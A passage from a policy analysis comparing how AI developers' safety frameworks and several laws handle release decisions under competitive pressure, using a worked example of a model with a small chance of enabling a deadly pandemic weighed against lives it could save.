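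Its current commitments therefore depend on the race:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk "is contained". It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If its competitors can all make strong arguments of that kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
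- Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to.

So the company commits to something like an upper limit when it is well ahead, and to a balancing test otherwise. This fits the conclusion that a developer in a race may go only as fast as it must to stay ahead. But the policy sets no such limit when the race is close, as it usually is.

If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends a model partly by pointing to rivals, it must compare their safeguards with its own, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that defense plays a major part in the decision, the board and an oversight trust must approve the report. These rules cover much of what a developer should have to show before using this defense. However, they don't require the developer to show that going ahead would prevent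 a rival's launch or make that launch safer, which is an important omission.

### A 0.5 percent chance of five million deaths

Suppose a company estimates that, even with its safeguards, there is a 0.5 percent chance that its new model will help someone release a virus that kills five million people, which amounts to 25,000 expected deaths. The company also expects the model to save 100,000 lives by speeding up medical research. If a risk must have a probability of at least 5 percent to count as substantial, this one does not. A balancing test would instead compare the expected deaths with the expected lives saved, which are four times as many.

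| Text | What the company would have to do | Do the 100,000 lives count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Hold the model back if the risk is "unreasonable" | Probably |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Cover the risk in its published framework if it is "material" | No, because it need not justify the release |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress | Submit the model to independent tests, and hold it back if the government blocks it | Unclear |
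| EU code | Hold the model back if the risk is above the level it set in advance | Only when it sets that level |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Add safeguards until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No |
| Google DeepMind | Add safeguards until the remaining risk is "acceptable" | Yes, to some extent |
| Anthropic | Explain why the benefits justify the risk | Yes |

A company that had written down 25,000 expected deaths would have trouble calling the risk immaterial or unforeseeable. If it lost that argument under the three state laws, it would have to address the virus in its framework, but it would not have to withhold the model. Under the other texts in force, the outcome depends on what the company itself considers acceptable, sufficient or justified. Raising the estimate from 0.5 to 5 percent would bring expected deaths to 250,000 and make the release much harder to defend, but no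 text sets a probability at which the answer must change.

If the company could instead offer the model only to vetted medical laboratories, the model would save 90,000 lives instead of 100,000, and the chance of the catastrophe would fall to 0.1 percent, or 5,000 expected deaths. A general release would then save 10,000 more lives but cause 20,000 more expected deaths, so it would be unjustified even though its total benefits are four times its total expected harm. OpenAI's safety group can recommend such a restricted release. Under its rule as written, Anthropic judges whether the benefits justify the risk, but is not expressly required to consider a safer way of getting most of those benefits.
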